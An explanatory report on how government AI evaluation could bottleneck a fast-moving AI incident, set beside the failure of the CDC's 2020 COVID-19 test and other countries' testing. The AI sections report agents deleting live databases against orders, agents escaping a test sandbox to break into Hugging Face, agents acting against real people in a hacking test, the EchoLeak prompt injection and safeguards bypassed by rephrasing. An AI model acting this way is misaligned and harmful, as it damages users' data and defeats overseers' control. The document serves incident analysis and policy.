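# Government AI Evaluation as a Bottleneck in a Fast-Moving Incident

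## What has to be evaluated in an AI emergency, and who may do it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. Developers, governments and outside research groups run most evaluations before a model goes on sale, on a timetable they can plan. In a fast-moving AI incident, harm can spread within hours or days, too quickly for that timetable. Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses which software tools to use and acts on the results. Over one weekend, several customers report that the agent has deleted their live databases. On Monday, the company announces a fix. By Friday, officials must decide whether to restrict the agent, accept the fix or, if they have already ordered the agent offline, let it return.

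Officials cannot make a sound decision until they have the test results it depends on, so it matters how many organizations can produce results they will accept. In February 2020, the only COVID-19 test that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and it malfunctioned in many of the public laboratories that received it. Other laboratories had the staff and equipment to test but were not allowed to use their own tests. The response to an AI emergency could fail in the same way if it relied on one official evaluator.

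Governments and companies have few procedures ready for an AI emergency. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI systems, calls for playbooks that specify when to revoke customers' access to a model or roll it back to an earlier version, and for exercises to test the playbooks in advance.

### Four evaluation tasks

Before Friday, someone has to reproduce the deletions, find out which other models would do the same, and test the company's fix. People outside the company then have to check the results. These tasks have quite different requirements.

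| Task | Model access | Staff | Computing power | Secret knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the behaviour | The exact version involved, with the same tools and settings | Engineers who can rebuild the situation | Modest, unless many agents acted together | Customer logs, the developer's hidden instructions to the model |
| Find other models that share it | Permission to query each model, sometimes with safety filters off | Few, once a working test exists | Small for each model | Often none; threat intelligence for hacking or weapons |
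| Test the fix | Old and new versions side by side | Specialists who can attack the fix | Large if the failure is rare | How the safeguards work and known ways around them |
| Check independently | Whatever the original testers had | People with no stake in the answer | At least as much as the original test | Whatever the original testers knew |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word fragment, and may include permission to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives full access to the internals. *Frontier AI Auditing*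 (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data and the company's own test results. Deeper access can reveal dangerous abilities that questioning alone misses, but it also gives an evaluator more to leak or misuse. Outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

Outside evaluators also get little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious problems. Officials with a Friday deadline want an answer in a fraction of the time a routine evaluation needs, and they will probably get a useful one only if the tests, contracts and access already exist.

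Reproduction comes first because early reports are unreliable. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* describes this case. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports of agent incidents for the paper and corrected 76 of them. They then turned reports into offline experiments. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database while the customer had forbidden changes. The researchers recreated the situation with the software's tests running against the live database, and built a control that differed only in using a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the live database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Without the control, the researchers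 couldn't have told whether using the live database caused the loss or whether agents with that task sometimes delete data anyway.

Wang and colleagues reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 such experiments. That rate somewhat overstates what to expect in an emergency, because the five current models in the main runs reproduced only 57 of the 108. Another 23 could be reproduced only with older or weaker models, which suggests that some mistakes are specific to particular versions. An official who tests the wrong version could therefore clear a model that is still failing for customers. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators should have the exact version, its settings, the same software environment, and logs of all the agent's inputs and outputs. Those logs may no longer exist when investigators need them. In 2025 Anthropic stored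 inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and ordinarily stored none for approved customers who had agreements to that effect.

Some incidents also depend on systems that only the developer has. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wang and colleagues recreated an early step in which agents with an impossible task began to use a message board that nobody had assigned to them. In their simulation, 11 of 35 such agents posted on the board. They could not recreate the escape because it relied on weaknesses in OpenAI's own infrastructure.

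Once a working experiment exists, running it on another model costs very little. Wang and colleagues put the price at between $0.54 and $47 for their whole collection. The five models in their results, from four developers, caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard present and in at most 1% without it, so restricting one company's product would have left much of the danger in place. Permission was a bigger obstacle than money, because when the researchers tried a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of the experiments. Testers who cannot get such filters lifted may learn least about the most dangerous cases.

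A fix is harder to judge than a failure because the evidence that it works is that nothing happened. By the statistics Wang and colleagues use, 30 harmless sessions in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 11%. For a failure that occurs once in a thousand sessions, a tester would need several thousand clean runs, enough for computing power to start to matter. Someone also has to try to break the fix. In the same experiments, safeguards that looked for particular wording in an agent's actions let some of the harm through once the researchers rephrased the attack. The five models caused no harm when a user had to confirm each action.

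Outsiders may not know enough to mount such an attack. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that meant an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant give away confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft addressed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues point out that investigators would need activity logs, the model's written reasoning and a record of what the patch changed to judge whether the patch was adequate. The public advisories contained none of these. Disclosure also carries a risk, because a list of successful ways around a safeguard is useful to attackers too.

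The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of what an independent check takes. Three people produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied, and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of word fragments, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of their analysis was deliberately misleading.

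OpenAI and the investigators also agreed on the limits of the inquiry. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The resulting account describes in detail what the agents did, but it includes no independent assessment of whether the fix works, which is what officials would care about most on Friday. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the wider access that METR had sought, including the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search training data. METR expected a full inquiry on those terms to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

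### Testing and deciding

METR could not order OpenAI to change anything. Testing produces findings, but the power to restrict or restore a model is separate and may belong to someone else. Two formal acts connect testing to that power. Certification is a formal statement that a system meets a stated requirement, and permission to use the system may depend on it. Accreditation is a formal finding that an evaluator is competent and independent enough to do a defined kind of test. In the database case, an evaluation might show that the repaired agent deleted live records in 2 of 4,000 sessions. A certificate would state that this rate falls within a limit officials had set. Accreditation would have established, preferably months earlier, that the laboratory knew how to run the test.

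Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of experts may issue an alert about a dangerous model, which may lead the EU's AI Office to evaluate it and the European Commission to request access. The panel has no independent power to compel access or require action, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). Current proposals differ widely on who would assess and approve models. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), lists some under which outside assessors would certify models against specific requirements and others under which a government body would both assess models and approve them before release.

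A country can have one decision-maker and many testers. If two agencies might issue contradictory orders about the same model, that is a good reason to give one of them the final decision, but not to let only one laboratory examine the model. The deciding body can still reduce the number of testers whose results count if it trusts only its own staff's results.

Officials can restrict a model on suspicion, before anyone has tested it, but they have a much harder time justifying its return without evidence. A slow evaluator therefore tends to prolong the effects of the first decision. Customers go without a useful service if officials restricted the model, and the harm continues if they didn't.

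### How one evaluator becomes the only one that counts

A body has exclusive authority over evaluation when only its evaluation counts. It can get that authority by law, or by being the only one that has access to the model, the tests or threat information, or the skills to evaluate it.

Suppose a statute lets a suspended model return only with a certificate from the national AI institute. A university laboratory shows within two days that the fix works, but the model stays offline for three more weeks while the institute clears its queue. No American body has such exclusive authority under Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on advanced AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that federal testing of models' hacking ability is voluntary.

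If one organization controls a model, it can prevent others from evaluating it even when no statute does. Imagine a model for dispatching ambulances that runs only on its developer's servers. If ambulances start going to the wrong addresses and the developer withdraws the model from outside use, other laboratories cannot test it, even though the law allows them to. Something similar happened after the Hugging Face attack, which was driven mainly by a research prototype. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the prototype as internal-only and not intended for release. METR could not query it, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers no longer could either. In such a case, a government without a right of access depends on the private company as much as anyone else does.

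The shortage can instead be of tests. An intelligence agency might learn from secret reports that criminals are using a model to disable a certain make of water pump, and write a test for that ability. Ten laboratories can run the model, but only the agency knows what to test for. Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified benchmark to define which models it covers. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to publish a set of tests alongside the classified process. Taylor, who helped set up the federal testing effort and now runs an AI company, responds to the worry that this would help adversaries by noting that the cryptographic algorithms protecting federal systems are public. The comparison seems only partly right. A published cipher stays safe because its users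 keep their keys secret, but a developer can train a model to pass a published test, and some test questions would teach an attacker something.

Skill is probably the slowest of these things to spread. If a model that controls chemical plants begins to set valves wrongly, there may be only one team of six people who understand both chemical processes and AI testing, even if the law allows any accredited laboratory to test the model, the developer opens its servers and the tests are public. Officials can waive a rule in an afternoon, but they cannot train another specialist within days. The government also starts with little capacity. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the Commerce Department's testing centre as tiny and without a permanent leader. AI tools can help a small team do more, as they did for METR, but they also introduce errors that the team may not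 catch.

These monopolies can overlap, so removing one may not be enough. A law that accredits ten more evaluators achieves little if the developer still decides who may query the model or if one agency still holds the only relevant test.

### Single points of failure and surge capacity

A single point of failure is a part whose failure stops the whole system because nothing else can do its job. An evaluator can fail in this sense without shutting down. It may have too many cases, rely on a faulty test or need to pause for its own safety reasons. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. The institute announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, that it could resume most evaluation activity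 that week. The damage such a pause does in an emergency depends on whether anyone else can run the missing tests.

Surge capacity means extra evaluators, computing power and access, arranged in advance for use when demand jumps. Arranging them in advance is the difficult part. OpenAI raised the processing limit for METR's investigators while their inquiry was under way, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The limit went from 40 million word fragments a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million, which METR found very helpful. According to Hugging Face's own forensic analysis, the attack under investigation had lasted two and a half days.

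## How the American COVID-19 test failed in early 2020

China posted the virus's genetic sequence on 10 January 2020, and the CDC finished a COVID-19 test for its own laboratory on 16 January. On 21 January, it used that test to confirm the first American case. Problems began when the agency tried to turn the test into a kit that other laboratories could use.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Historically Unprepared* (2022) is the fullest day-by-day account. The committee's majority staff interviewed many of the people involved for the report, and some of those people still disagree about what went wrong.

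### Building the kit

The job fell to the Respiratory Virus Diagnostic lab, a small research group at CDC headquarters in Atlanta. The lab had two or three scientists, a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year and no procedures for manufacturing a kit, according to *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the health department that oversees both the CDC and the FDA. On 15 January its lead scientist, Stephen Lindstrom, asked for about 20 more people. He got about 13, some of them part-time.

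To check that a test works, a laboratory needs something that contains the virus's genetic material. The CDC had no virus samples yet, and outside manufacturers wanted a week or two to make a synthetic substitute. Lindstrom's group asked the CDC's Core lab, which was already making the kit's chemicals, to make the substitute too. The Core lab didn't normally make both at the same time, because a trace of the substitute in the chemicals would make the test react to samples that contained no virus. The inspector general found that Lindstrom's group insisted, but Lindstrom told the Senate investigators that he had left the choice to the Core lab. The Core lab agreed and took extra precautions.

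On 3 February the CDC applied to the FDA for an emergency use authorization (EUA), which allows the use of an unapproved medical product during a declared emergency. The FDA had discussed the test's design with the CDC for weeks, and it granted the EUA the next day. The FDA's review had little chance of catching the fault. Outside laboratory experts explain in the CDC Advisory Committee to the Director's *Review of the Shortcomings of CDC's First COVID-19 Test* (2023) that the application relied on data from the version of the test that the CDC used in-house. The CDC ran its final check on the kits for other laboratories after it had the authorization.

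That check took place on 6 February, and accounts of it conflict. According to NPR's *CDC Report*, which drew on an internal CDC "root-cause analysis" that the agency had not published, staff first used the wrong procedure. When they used the right one, the result suggested that 33% of kits could fail, but the kits were shipped anyway. Officials told NPR that Lindstrom still had time to hold the kits back and decided not to. The inspector general, citing the same CDC review, reports that staff noticed the discrepancy only after shipping. Lindstrom says he saw one false positive, repeated the test five times without seeing another, and concluded that the kit had passed. He puts the false-positive rates for the two components that later caused trouble at about 3% and 6%. The advisory committee replied that even those rates were far too high for a sound test.

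Whoever is right about the timing, the CDC had not decided in advance what failure rate would stop a shipment. It also had no independent quality unit to overrule the people who had designed the kit and were under pressure to deliver it.

### Why N1 and N3 gave false signals

The CDC's kit used PCR, a method that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. Short pieces of DNA called primers mark the stretch, and another piece, the probe, gives off light as the copies accumulate. The kit tested for three stretches of the virus, N1, N2 and N3. N1 and N2 occur only in the new virus. The CDC included N3, which also occurs in related coronaviruses, so that the test would still work if the virus mutated elsewhere. A separate control tested for a human gene to show that the swab had picked up a usable sample.

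Before testing patients, each laboratory had to try the kit on material that contained no virus, which should have produced no reaction. At many laboratories the N3 component reacted anyway, and at a few N1 did. Under the kit's instructions, a result was inconclusive if only one or two of the three viral components reacted, so a faulty N3 could keep a healthy person from getting a negative result. The laboratories' check worked as a safeguard, catching the problem before they reported any patients' results, but they then had no usable test.

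The CDC published its explanation almost two years later, in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). The researchers ran the components in wells that contained only water, and N1 gave a false signal in 2% of them and N3 in 97%. Sequencing the N1 products revealed synthetic viral DNA with four single-letter differences from the real virus, which matched a template that the CDC had made at about the same time as the kits. An earlier batch of N1 was clean, so the contamination must have happened after the chemicals were made, during quality checks or packaging. A trace would have been enough, because the test's detection limit was five copies of the target per reaction, according to the CDC's design paper, *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel*.

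N3 had a different problem. Its probe and one of its primers could stick to each other, and the reaction then copied the pair and gave off light even when no virus was present. Standard design software predicted this pairing. Lee and colleagues found no contamination in N3, and they saw the same pairing in N3 chemicals from a commercial supplier, though in only 0.5% to 2% of wells. The 97% figure may overstate what laboratories saw in February 2020, because the researchers also tested kits that were 21 months old and found that false signals became more common with age.

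Lindstrom disputes much of this. He blames contamination from the Core lab for the problem with N1 and suspects it also caused the problem with N3. He points to a commercial laboratory that ran his design for a month and saw no trouble with N3. That is some evidence against a gross design flaw, but it is compatible with a flaw that shows up mainly in older or badly stored material. The advisory committee found the CDC's explanation of N3 more convincing. It didn't try to settle which laboratory had contaminated N1, because it thought the lessons were the same either way.

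### Three weeks of waiting

The CDC sent kits to 93 laboratories between 6 and 10 February, according to the count it gave the Senate investigators. Nebraska's public laboratory reported a problem on 8 February. The same day, Jennifer Rakeman, the director of New York City's laboratory, began getting panicked emails from colleagues elsewhere. By 21 February, 36 laboratories had reported trouble with N3 and 6 with N1, while 7 had reported that the kit worked. Reporting was voluntary, and the CDC heard from only about half of the recipients. Roughly four in five of those had a problem with N3. Kamb (2020) reported in the Seattle Times article *'Single point of failure'* that all but eight laboratories in the country stopped testing.

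The CDC first assumed that the fault was in manufacturing and made new chemicals, but the false signals came back. It then cleaned the Core lab's equipment, but N3 failed again on 19 February. Lindstrom says that he submitted orders to two commercial manufacturers on 15 February but that the agency didn't place them until 20 and 21 February. On 22 February Timothy Stenzel, who ran the FDA's diagnostics office, flew to Atlanta. He found that Lindstrom's lab was handling patients' samples, some of them positive, in the same room where it worked on the kits, which the FDA wouldn't have let a commercial manufacturer do.

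Some CDC officials were also slow to learn of the problems. Those responsible for the laboratory response told the advisory committee that they had not heard promptly about the states' complaints, and had not learned of the failed 6 February check for months. State and private laboratories didn't know how serious the problem was either, and the committee thought that some of them could have developed their own tests sooner if they had known.

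On 24 February the Association of Public Health Laboratories, which represents about 120 laboratories, asked the FDA to let its members make and use their own tests. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, replied on 26 February that they would still need an EUA, and offered a template to speed up the application. Later that day the FDA told laboratories they could use their existing kits if they left out N3.

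This fix needed no new chemicals. No laboratory had reported a problem with N2, and few had reported one with N1, so many laboratories had probably had a usable test for 18 days. The CDC had reason to be careful, because until it knew why N3 was failing, it couldn't be sure that the other components were sound, and some of the N1 was in fact contaminated. But each laboratory could check N1 and N2 for itself, the same way it had found the problem with N3.

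On 27 February the CDC sent remade kits to seven laboratories for a trial. On 29 February the FDA authorized New York State's own test and relaxed its rule for other laboratories. Those with federal certification for complex testing could now use their own tests as soon as they had validated them and notified the FDA, and then had 15 days to apply for an EUA. The new CDC test was usable in 46 public laboratories by 3 March and in 62 by 5 March.

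### How the emergency closed the ordinary route

In normal times, an American hospital laboratory that meets federal quality standards can design a test, validate it and use it on its own patients. Laboratories call these "home brew" tests. *Modifying laboratory testing via home brew during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Moran, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) describes a long-running dispute over these tests between laboratories and the FDA. The FDA claimed authority over the tests but mostly left them alone.

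The health secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January, and on 4 February he made the separate determination that FDA authorization letters cite as the legal basis for emergency use authorizations (EUAs). From then on, the FDA expected a laboratory to have an EUA before it used its own COVID-19 test on patients. The EUA procedure was meant to get new tests out faster, but it closed the route that hospital laboratories normally used to introduce their own tests. The CDC held the only EUA, although no law named it as the country's only source of tests.

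The University of Washington's clinical laboratory in Seattle was working on a test throughout this change. In mid-January, when it could still have used a home-brew test without an EUA, it started by ordering chemicals and running early validation studies. Moran and colleagues, some of whom worked at the university, report that the laboratory needed authorization and also lacked viral material that was safe to handle in an ordinary laboratory. It couldn't finish validating the test without that material. The university lobbied Congress to let certified laboratories start before the FDA had authorized them. In the last week of February, infected patients turned up in Seattle and provided the material, and on 29 February the rule changed. Staff finished the validation over one weekend and began testing in the first week of March. *In vivo antiviral host transcriptional response to SARS-CoV-2*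 reports that they had tested more than 550,000 samples by 16 August, or more than 3,000 a day.

Both obstacles disappeared in the same week, so the case doesn't quite show that the rule prevented a month of testing at that rate in Seattle. A national supply of safe viral material in early February might have helped as much as a waiver.

The Seattle Flu Study, a separate project with links to the university, had a validated test by 7 February, and on 27 February it found the first evidence that the virus was spreading within the community. But its laboratory lacked the federal certification it needed to give results to patients. The FDA's new policy didn't help, since it covered only certified laboratories. On 9 March the researchers learned that they had to stop testing, and they could not resume with results for patients until 23 March.

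### The FDA's defence

The FDA denies that it kept laboratories out of testing. "Laboratories always have had the ability to develop tests from day one," its spokeswoman Stephanie Caccomo told Kamb. She added that some had misunderstood the process and overestimated the work involved.

A fair amount of evidence supports her. The FDA drafted application templates for the CDC and other developers within days of receiving the genetic sequence, according to MDIC's *Opening Session*, a page introducing a presentation on emergency testing. Medtech Insight's *FDA Responds To Coronavirus By Getting Out First Emergency-Use Novel Coronavirus Diagnostic* reported at the time that the declaration of 31 January also allowed the agency to invite applications from commercial companies. FDA officials told the Senate committee that only six laboratories had notified them of a test in the first week of February,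 that two of the six tests had problems, and that very few laboratories had finished one by the end of the month. Companies also had commercial reasons to hold back, because the government had not promised to buy their tests and nobody knew in January how large the market would be.

The timeline supports only part of this defence. A laboratory could have applied in early February. But Caccomo's sentence refers to developing a test, and a laboratory that had developed one still couldn't use it on patients without an EUA. Virginia's health department told the committee that the state's academic hospitals were reluctant to take on testing, partly because of the FDA's requirements. Public laboratories had seen no point in applying. Scott Becker, who ran their association, told Kamb that the CDC had always had them covered.

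After the FDA relaxed the rule, the University of Washington started testing within about a week, the commercial company LabCorp on 6 March and its competitor Quest on 9 March. The commercial laboratories' association blamed the earlier delay on uncertainty about what the rules allowed and on the difficulty of getting viral material. The speed of the response suggests that the rule had held back at least some testing, but it doesn't prove this, because the discovery of local spread in the same week would have pushed laboratories to hurry anyway. The FDA observed that few tests were ready in February, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because a laboratory has little reason to finish a test it doesn't expect to be able to use.

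The FDA's caution had a purpose. After the FDA relaxed the rule, it found that some laboratories had not validated their tests properly. Joshua Sharfstein, who as a senior FDA official had helped adapt the EUA process for diagnostic tests during the 2009 swine flu outbreak, told Kamb that the FDA could have taken a middle course by letting the CDC and several other laboratories use their own tests simultaneously under EUAs. He said the agency probably hadn't anticipated the scale of the problem.

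### What the reviews blamed

The CDC's root-cause analysis focused on why the agency had failed to notice the fault before shipping, and blamed poor document control and incorrect quality checks. The inspector general found that staff had used about four different versions of the quality-control procedures, one for the trial batch, one for the FDA application, one for internal approval and one in the instructions to the states. Two incompatible document systems made it hard to tell which version was current. When the response grew into an agency-wide operation, a laboratory task force reported progress to the leadership but didn't supervise the science. The auditors also gave the CDC some credit for producing a working kit within two months of the sequence's release.

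The advisory committee looked for the underlying causes of the failure. The three CDC laboratories that made the kit had never been under one leader. The agency's emergency plan included no backup for test development and no arrangements for bringing in private companies, even though poor planning had already hampered its Zika test. The committee concluded that failures across the agency were responsible, with "no single point of failure" for the test.

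Becker, by contrast, said that public laboratories had ended up with "a single point of failure". Both descriptions can be true, because many things went wrong inside the CDC and the country had no other authorized test when they did. The reviews recommend better leadership, quality control and staffing, which would make another bad kit less likely but do much less to help a laboratory that received one.

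### Which cause would have been enough?

The delay had at least three causes: a faulty kit, a rule that blocked substitutes, and the lack of a plan in case the kit failed.

If laboratories had been free to use their own tests, the kit's failure would still have delayed testing, but probably for less time, and the delay would have varied from place to place. A German design was public from 17 January and the CDC's recipe from 24 January. Well-equipped laboratories could have started testing as soon as they had material for validation, and smaller ones could have sent them samples.

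If the kit had worked and the rule had stayed, public laboratories would have begun testing around 10 February, and February's gap would largely have disappeared. A shortage would probably have followed in March. Moran and colleagues put the public health system's share of American laboratory testing at under 10%, and Matthew Pottinger, then deputy national security adviser, told the Senate investigators that the CDC doesn't make tests at scale. By early April, commercial laboratories were doing more than 80% of the country's COVID-19 testing.

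The lack of a plan would not have caused harm by itself. The same arrangement had worked in 2009, when the CDC's swine flu kits reached laboratories within weeks and nobody needed a backup.

None of the three problems would have caused the February gap alone, but the faulty kit and the rule together were enough, and the missing plan made the gap longer. Officials could have acted in the week of 10 February if they had had a second supplier under contract, or an agreement on when to drop a component or waive the rule. Lawyers at the health department later recommended standby contracts with commercial laboratories for this reason.

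Through January and February, the CDC generally restricted testing to people with symptoms who had been to China or had been in contact with a traveller or a known case. Michigan's health department believes it missed many cases as a result. Even working kits would therefore have found fewer infections than one might expect, unless the CDC had also widened its criteria. The restriction also made the shortage harder to see. A federal briefing of 26 February put the CDC's capacity at 400 specimens a day and called it "more than adequate" for current demand.

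### How much harm the delay did

In January and February the CDC's laboratory in Atlanta tested 3,291 specimens from about 1,195 people. It averaged fewer than 80 specimens a day from 19 January, when states began sending samples, while South Korea reported 20,000 tests a day. In the first 11 days of March, with corrected kits and looser rules, American laboratories tested more than 18,000 specimens, or about 1,600 a day. California told the Senate investigators that hospital isolation rooms had run short while patients waited for CDC results.

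The Senate committee says that working kits reached laboratories at least three weeks late, and that some state laboratories couldn't test for at least four to six weeks. It estimates that tens of thousands of Americans had probably caught the virus by 29 February. Officials took the low number of positive tests as a sign that the virus wasn't spreading, so they delayed measures such as limits on gatherings.

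It is much less certain how many infections or deaths the delay caused. Neither the Senate committee nor the inspector general gives a figure. The advisory committee writes that late testing contributed to the early failures of the response, particularly in New York City. It cites a modelling study by Pei, Kandula and Shaman, which estimates the effect of earlier control measures. Using that study to estimate the deaths caused by the faulty kit would require knowing how many days sooner mayors and governors would have acted if they had seen more positive tests, and there is no good way to measure that. The virus was already in the country. Kelly Wroblewski of the public laboratories' association told BuzzFeed News, for *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws*, that the kit's failure certainly hadn't caused the initial spread, though the three weeks without a test had felt like "driving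 blind".

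## What happened where more laboratories were allowed to test

South Korea and the United States both authorized their first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020. The United States authorized the CDC's kit, which most public laboratories soon found they couldn't use. South Korea authorized a test from a private company, Kogene Biotech, and by 7 February almost 50 hospitals and private laboratories there had begun testing.

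### South Korea

South Korea had learned from an earlier failure. When MERS, a deadlier coronavirus, reached the country in May 2015, the national disease control agency at first did all the testing. It added local government laboratories on 30 May and hospitals and commercial laboratories in early June, when the outbreak was already near its peak. No approved test existed, so these laboratories lost time working out which research-grade products they could trust. The government then created an emergency authorization procedure and a standing group of officials and private experts. Private laboratories took about 60 days to start testing when the government first used the procedure, for Zika in 2016, and ten days in 2020.

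Officials met the companies at Seoul's train station on 27 January, a week after the country's first case. They promised that emergency approval was coming and told the companies to hurry, according to The Japan Times (2020). Over the next two days the disease control agency invited applications and published its own testing method. A company's kit had to perform at least as well as that method in trials by the agency and the Korean Society for Laboratory Medicine. To qualify, laboratories had to complete training and correctly test artificial samples. In effect, South Korea was able to accredit its extra laboratories in about a week because it had already worked out how to do it.

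Public laboratories were doing about 160 tests a day before the private ones joined, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Changes in Medical Guidelines to Allow Testing Without Traveling to China*. After a second company won approval, 38 hospitals and 8 testing firms could together do about 5,000 a day, the newspaper reported in *Emergency Approval Granted for Additional COVID-19 Diagnostic Kits*. On 18 February, doctors found a case linked to a large church in Daegu. Two days later the authorities began testing about 9,000 of its members and added another 31 medical institutions to the network.

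For a short time, South Korea also depended heavily on one product, because Kogene's was the only company kit that worked. A hidden fault in it would have stopped hospitals from testing. But the public laboratories could fall back on the agency's method, and other companies were already applying for approval.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany had fewer restrictions to lift because its laboratories already worked without central control. Researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin had published a test design in mid-January that other laboratories could set up themselves. Matthias Orth, who works at a hospital laboratory in Stuttgart, told the Guardian that he didn't have to wait for the health minister to call before testing. Dawn repeated the remark and added that private laboratories had offered tests before health insurers paid for them. The government also worked to mobilize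 public and private laboratories, according to Lothar Wieler, who then ran the national public health institute, and his colleagues Rexroth and Gottschalk. All three were involved in the response, so this is partly an account of their own work.

In the week of 16 March, more than 170 German laboratories were together doing over 15,000 tests a day, according to Prospect. By the end of the month, a single laboratory in Cologne was doing 5,000 a day, about half the United Kingdom's total. Germany did 408,000 tests in the week beginning 30 March, according to official data reported in The Local's *How Germany showed the way when it came to coronavirus testing* (2020).

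Britain had a working test early but too few laboratories to run it. Public Health England, the national public health agency, developed the test in January 2020. In 2019 the agency and the National Health Service could together do about 1,000 diagnostic tests a day. Capacity for COVID-19 tests reached 2,100 a day on 8 March and about 5,000 by the middle of the month, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Module 7 Closing Submissions* (2025), its evidence to the public inquiry into the pandemic. The inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) found that a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity had led to a temporary halt in widespread community testing by March 2020, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. Policymakers then had little data on how fast the virus was spreading, much as in the United States, where the first test kit had failed.

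The government responded by building very large "Lighthouse" laboratories, the first of which opened in Milton Keynes on 9 April. National capacity reached 100,000 tests a day around 1 May, 200,000 at the end of May and 500,000 at the end of October.

Critics such as Paul Nurse, who led the Francis Crick Institute, a research centre in London, argued that the government should have made more use of existing university and research laboratories. The Department of Health and Social Care replies that small laboratories couldn't have reached the necessary scale and would have been hard to connect to a national network of testing sites, home kits and data systems. That argument is good for October, when the country needed half a million tests a day, but weaker for March, when a few thousand extra tests would have doubled the national total and the first Lighthouse laboratory had yet to open. The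 government could have used the small laboratories while it built the large ones.

The countries' figures are easier to compare after dividing by population. Some are for tests done and others for capacity, which is usually higher.

| Country | Date in 2020 | Tests a day | Per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1–11 March | About 1,600 done | 5 |
| South Korea | Late March | 15,000–20,000 done | 290–380 |
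| Germany | Week of 16 March | Over 15,000 done | 180 |
| Germany | Week of 30 March | About 58,000 done | 700 |
| United Kingdom | 8 March | Capacity for 2,100 | 31 |
| United Kingdom | 27 March | Capacity for 10,949 | 160 |
| United Kingdom | 1 May | Capacity for 100,000 | 1,500 |

The American figure is the earliest except for Britain's first, and it rose quickly once commercial manufacturers began shipping millions of tests in March.

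Opening testing to more laboratories explains only part of these differences. South Korea had domestic companies that could make the kits and recent experience of a similar virus. In early February it changed its guidelines so that doctors could test people who hadn't been to China, while the CDC kept its narrower criteria for most of the month. Germany had a large diagnostics industry, and Britain's Department of Health and Social Care gives the lack of such an industry as one reason for Britain's slow start.

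Testing's effect on survival is even harder to determine. Christian Drosten, whose team designed the Charité test, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) that extensive testing largely explained why Germany had so few deaths relative to its number of infections. Some of that effect is statistical, because a country that tests widely finds more mild cases, which lowers its death rate per known case even if testing saves no lives. Germany also had 621 acute-care hospital beds per 100,000 people, compared with 275 in Italy and 228 in the UK, according to The Conversation.

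### Swine flu and Zika in the United States

Two earlier American outbreaks raise fewer of these comparison problems because they involved the same agencies and much the same law. In both, laboratories used tests that the FDA had not authorized. *CDC Whistleblower Identified the "Fatal Flaw" in Testing Years Ago*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes both cases.

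In 2009 public laboratories had working CDC kits for H1N1, or swine flu, but there weren't enough authorized tests for everyone else. A federal review found that the FDA had authorized most of the additional tests well after demand peaked. When the FDA considered tighter control of tests that laboratories had developed themselves, a CDC task force called to ask it to hold off. Doctors still complained of shortages, so the laboratories' own tests eased the shortage but didn't end it.

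During the Zika outbreak of 2016, the CDC had two tests. Its laboratory in Puerto Rico had designed one that also detected dengue and chikungunya, and the FDA authorized that test in March. Robert Lanciotti's CDC laboratory in Colorado had designed a simpler one, which at least 20 state laboratories made from his recipe. Public laboratories in Tampa and Jacksonville used the simpler test because the official kits weren't available at first, and didn't switch until December.

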